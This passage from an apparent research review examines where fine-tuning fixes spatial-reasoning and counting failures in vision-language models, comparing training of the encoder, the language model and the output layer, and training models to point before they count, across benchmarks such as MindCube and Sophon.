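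A software fault could have distorted these findings. Gazak and colleagues noticed that vLLM, a common program for running language models, silently ignores LoRA updates to the vision encoder unless they are merged into the weights. They merged them, but without that step a model with a fine-tuned encoder scores the same as one whose encoder was not fine-tuned, so encoder training would appear useless whatever its real effect.

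### Questions about several photographs

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the simplest version of the experiment on the MindCube benchmark in *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views*. Each question comes with several photographs of one scene from different viewpoints and asks about objects out of sight from one of those viewpoints, such as what is to the left of a jar as seen from the fourth photograph. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on question-answer pairs and tested it on 1,050 questions.

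| Trained part (accuracy in %) | All questions | Camera turns on the spot | Camera moves among objects | Camera moves around objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.81 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 45.2 |
| Encoder only | 37.81 | 30.5 | 37.0 | 45.6 |
| Language model only | 51.43 | 34.0 | 50.0 | 68.8 |
| Everything | 52.67 | 34.5 | 52.5 | 67.6 |

Fine-tuning the language model alone recovered 92% of the gain. Fine-tuning the encoder as well added 13 correct answers out of 1,050, which could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is almost entirely in the language model.

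That conclusion is stronger than the design allows. Qwen2.5-VL encodes each photograph separately and without access to the question, so only its language model can combine two views or imagine a turn to the left. A task that consists mostly of such steps will make the language model look like the part to fine-tune, however good or bad the encoder is. The encoder also had only 57 updates, at a learning rate the researchers chose by comparing scores for the whole model. They call this an early stage of training, although the score for training the whole model equals the one in their main results.

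Accuracy on questions in which the camera turns on the spot did not improve under any condition. All four versions stayed at or below the 36% expected from guessing, so the experiment does not identify a bottleneck for these questions.

Cui and colleagues, who traced the left-right distinction to the encoder's position code, ran a component swap on SpatialLadder, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B with extra spatial training. From the results, they attributed the gain in accuracy to the tuned language model.

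This is compatible with their main result, because the encoder can be the source of the direction while the language model is the part that improves. A model may receive the right layout and still mix up which object the question asks about. Cui and colleagues found this confusion in most of the remaining errors, where the models gave the same relation whichever object came first in the question. The SpatialLadder result only weakly supports MindCube, because both studies used the same small model.

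### Training only the output layer

The evidence from counting seems to contradict Sophon. Alghisi and colleagues, whose probes recovered the count almost perfectly from the last vector, trained only the output layer of five VLMs. In models that use the same weights to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, they separated the two so that training could not change how the prompt is embedded.

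The training set had 4,860 synthetic images of one to nine shapes, and the test images showed shapes and colours in new combinations. A separate run used 3,000 photographs for training and 480 others for testing.

| Model (accuracy in %) | Shapes, before | Shapes, after | Photographs, before | Photographs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 52.3 | 73.5 | 67.1 | 70.5 |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7 | 66.6 | 46.3 | 51.0 |
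| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5 | 81.1 | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9 | 89.3 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7 | 80.1 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

The largest gain was 21 points, on shapes. On photographs the average gain was 4.5 points, or about 21 images.

A retrained output layer is itself a linear probe, because it computes one weighted sum of the last vector for each word. Yet it reached only 67–89%, while the other probe on the same vector was nearly perfect. That probe had an easier task, with more than twice as many training images and test images that showed the same shapes and colours as its training images. The lower figure is therefore a better estimate of how well a linear readout can recover the count for new objects.

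On Sophon, training only the output layer of Qwen2.5-VL recovered 10–19% of the gain from training the language model. Several differences between the studies could explain this result.

Before fine-tuning, the counting models were already right 46–75% of the time with nine possible answers, so their last vectors were fairly close to producing the right digit, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-7B was at chance on Sophon with two possible answers. Sophon also mixes directions, yes-or-no questions and comparisons, and the direct evidence of a readable signal at the last token covers only left and right.

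Alghisi and colleagues also trained the output layer for longer, running 50 epochs (passes through the training set) with learning rates of up to 0.01 on the synthetic images. The probes in Sophon distinguished left from right at the last token with 80–86% accuracy, so a well-trained output layer should come close to that on left–right questions. Running this counting recipe on Sophon would show whether the weak result comes from the short training or from a signal that does not carry over to new images.

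The counting study's main limitation is that it had no control in which other layers trained. Its 21-point gain shows that training the output layer can help, but not that this is the best place to intervene. Some of the same researchers later provided a rough comparison in *Getting to the Point* (Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues, 2026). They attached LoRA corrections to the encoder, the connector and the language model of four newer VLMs and trained them on the same kind of images. This removed 69–99% of the models' errors on one to nine shapes, compared with 39–57% when only the output layer was trained. The models differ between the two studies, but the gap suggests that fixing a large part of the counting errors requires changes before the output layer, as in Sophon.

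### Teaching a model to point before it counts

*Getting to the Point* mainly tests what to train the model to write. One version learned to answer with only the count, and the other learned to list each object's coordinates, from left to right and top to bottom, before giving the count. Both versions were trained on the same images, each with at most nine objects.

On new images with one to nine shapes, both versions did well (93–100% for direct answers and almost 100% with pointing). They differed on images with 10 to 18 shapes, more than either had counted in training. For the third score in the table, a program ignores the model's final number and counts the coordinates it wrote.

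| Model (accuracy in %, 10–18 shapes) | Trained to answer directly | Trained to point: written answer | Trained to point: number of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 31.7 | 19.5 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.9 | 46.5 | 94.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 31.1 | 72.4 | 92.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 45.4 | 97.3 | 98.1 |

Direct training hardly helped on images outside the training range, where InternVL3.5 scored 46.4% before training and 45.4% after. Models trained to point located nearly all the objects but often miscounted the points they had listed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answer matched the number of points it listed only 21% of the time, compared with 99% for InternVL3.5. Text-only language models also have trouble counting long lists, so pointing moved part of the error from the image to the text.

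When the trained models received the correct coordinates as text with a black image, their accuracy changed by about one point at most. Removing one coordinate from the list lowered accuracy by 82 to 94 points, because the models did not go back to the image to find the missing object. Training therefore taught the models to extract one position at a time and then count the positions in the text, but it did not repair the direct path from visual tokens to a number.

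The coordinates matter too. In another version, the models learned to write an "X" for each object instead of its position. They still scored above 97% on one to nine shapes, but at most about 37% on larger numbers. Without positions, the model cannot keep track of which objects it has already listed.

Training the models to point also changed the layer at which they stop using the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, patching the visual tokens between pairs of images with different counts, one layer at a time, stopped having an effect at around layers 18 to 22. The effect faded gradually in the version trained to answer directly, depending on the number of objects, but ended at about the same layer for every number from one to nine in the version trained to point. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3.5 behaved similarly, at other depths, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B showed little difference between the two kinds of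 training.

Alghisi and colleagues suggest that direct counting needs more layers as the number of objects grows, and may eventually run out of layers. This fits the table, since a model that writes one coordinate at a time needs to find only one object per step, regardless of the total. But the patching covered only images on which both versions are nearly always right, so it does not establish that needing a fixed number of layers causes the better results on larger numbers.

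Prompting the models to list coordinates first, without training them to do so, lowered their accuracy on 10 to 18 shapes. InternVL3.5's accuracy fell from 46.8% to 24.4% on a sample of the test. Even after training, counting the points the models listed gave only 16–34% accuracy on photographs of 11 to 20 household objects, many of them stacked or partly hidden.

Wang and colleagues improved MindCube scores with a similar method. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write a small map of each object's coordinates, reason in words and then answer. The model reached 57.8%, compared with 52.7% when trained on answers alone. Training it to write only the map and the answer gave 54.3%, although the maps were more accurate. As with the listed points, writing a correct layout is not enough if the model cannot use it to answer.

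### How far the repair reaches

In Sophon, the gains from fine-tuning mostly do not extend to new layouts and colours, which suggests that fine-tuning did not restore a general ability to see relations.

Rotation is the clearest exception. After training on 1,000 mixed examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged whether two rotated sets were aligned with at least 85% accuracy, up from 52%, but it named the direction of rotation correctly only 51% of the time. The large closed models are also better at judging alignment than direction on this test. Training on 1,000 rotation examples alone left accuracy on direction at 51% and lowered accuracy on shifts from 47% to 30.5%. The model's estimates of the angle seemed to improve, with the average error falling from 22.3 degrees to 10.5, but it had learned which angles are typical, and 44% of its answers were one of just three values.

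Training transfers better in one direction between the coordinate systems than in the other. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on all layouts, only on x–y grids, or only on polar grids.

| Test images (accuracy in %) | Untrained | All layouts | Only x–y grids | Only polar grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x–y grid | 55.4 | 88.0 | 93.0 | 77.6 |
| Line | 45.0 | 79.5 | 66.2 | 72.8 |
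| Polar grid | 50.8 | 62.0 | 51.7 | 67.3 |

Training the model on x–y grids did not improve its accuracy on polar grids. On polar direction questions, accuracy fell from 51% to 26% because the model answered with words such as "left" where the question called for "inward" or "outward", so part of the poor transfer comes from vocabulary. The same training raised accuracy on polar grids by 8.5 points in LLaVA-OneVision and 13 points in LLaVA-NeXT.

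The trained models scored 11 to 30 points lower when the dots had new colours, and three of the four scored 17 to 26 points lower when red and blue swapped roles. The models stayed above chance in both cases. Other changes in appearance, such as square markers, a black background or a different resolution, mostly made little difference. The models had learned a rule about positions, but they had partly tied it to the colours of the training images.

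The training also made the model worse at some tasks. With the earlier language-model layers trained, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named up–down shifts correctly 95% of the time when each set had one dot but only 52% with 30 dots, although the training images had at least that many. Its left–right accuracy stayed high throughout.

The encoder barely changed during fine-tuning. After 1,000 examples, probes on Qwen's encoder scored within one point of those on the original encoder. After 10,000, the best probe for direction was 2.9 points better, while the model's accuracy had risen by 34.5 points. Gazak and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning routes existing perception to the answer instead of improving perception. When asked to describe the image before answering, the trained models mostly gave worse descriptions than they had before training. LLaVA-OneVision's descriptions mentioned the correct direction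 62% of the time before training and 33% after. This is consistent with a repair limited to the trained task, though training on one-word answers may also have made the models worse at describing images.

Outside Sophon, the effect was small. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 88.8% to 93.2% on BLINK's 143 spatial questions after 1,000 examples, a gain of about six questions, and fell somewhat with more examples. LLaVA-NeXT lost seven points on BLINK and gained six to nine on What'sUp.

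### Where training the encoder might help

Training only the encoder brought small gains in Sophon. On the mixed test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 54.7% before training to about 63%, and adding more examples didn't raise it further. On the version with equal numbers of each answer, only Idefics3 gained, by six points. The probes on Idefics3's final encoder layer stayed within 1.5 points of their original scores, so the encoder probably learned to present the same information in a form that suits the frozen language model, which would mean the repair was made upstream of the fault.

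But these tests were unlikely to favour fine-tuning the encoder, because encoders already capture the relevant information in the test images. Before any fine-tuning, probes decoded shifts and changes of scale in Sophon almost perfectly, so encoder training had almost nothing to add. Encoder training is more likely to help with rotation, which the probes decoded much less well.

Longer training of the whole model does improve encoders, as the coloured-grid probes showed for Qwen3-VL-8B. Choosing a different encoder before training also changed LLaVA's score considerably on one counting benchmark. Both changed the encoder far more than training a small LoRA correction on 1,000 examples does.

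A freezing experiment with objects smaller than a patch, or in one of the encoder's blind spots, would test the opposite case, where the encoder loses the information. If the evidence is missing from the encoder's output, training the language model should do little more than improve its guesses, and any further gain should require training the encoder.
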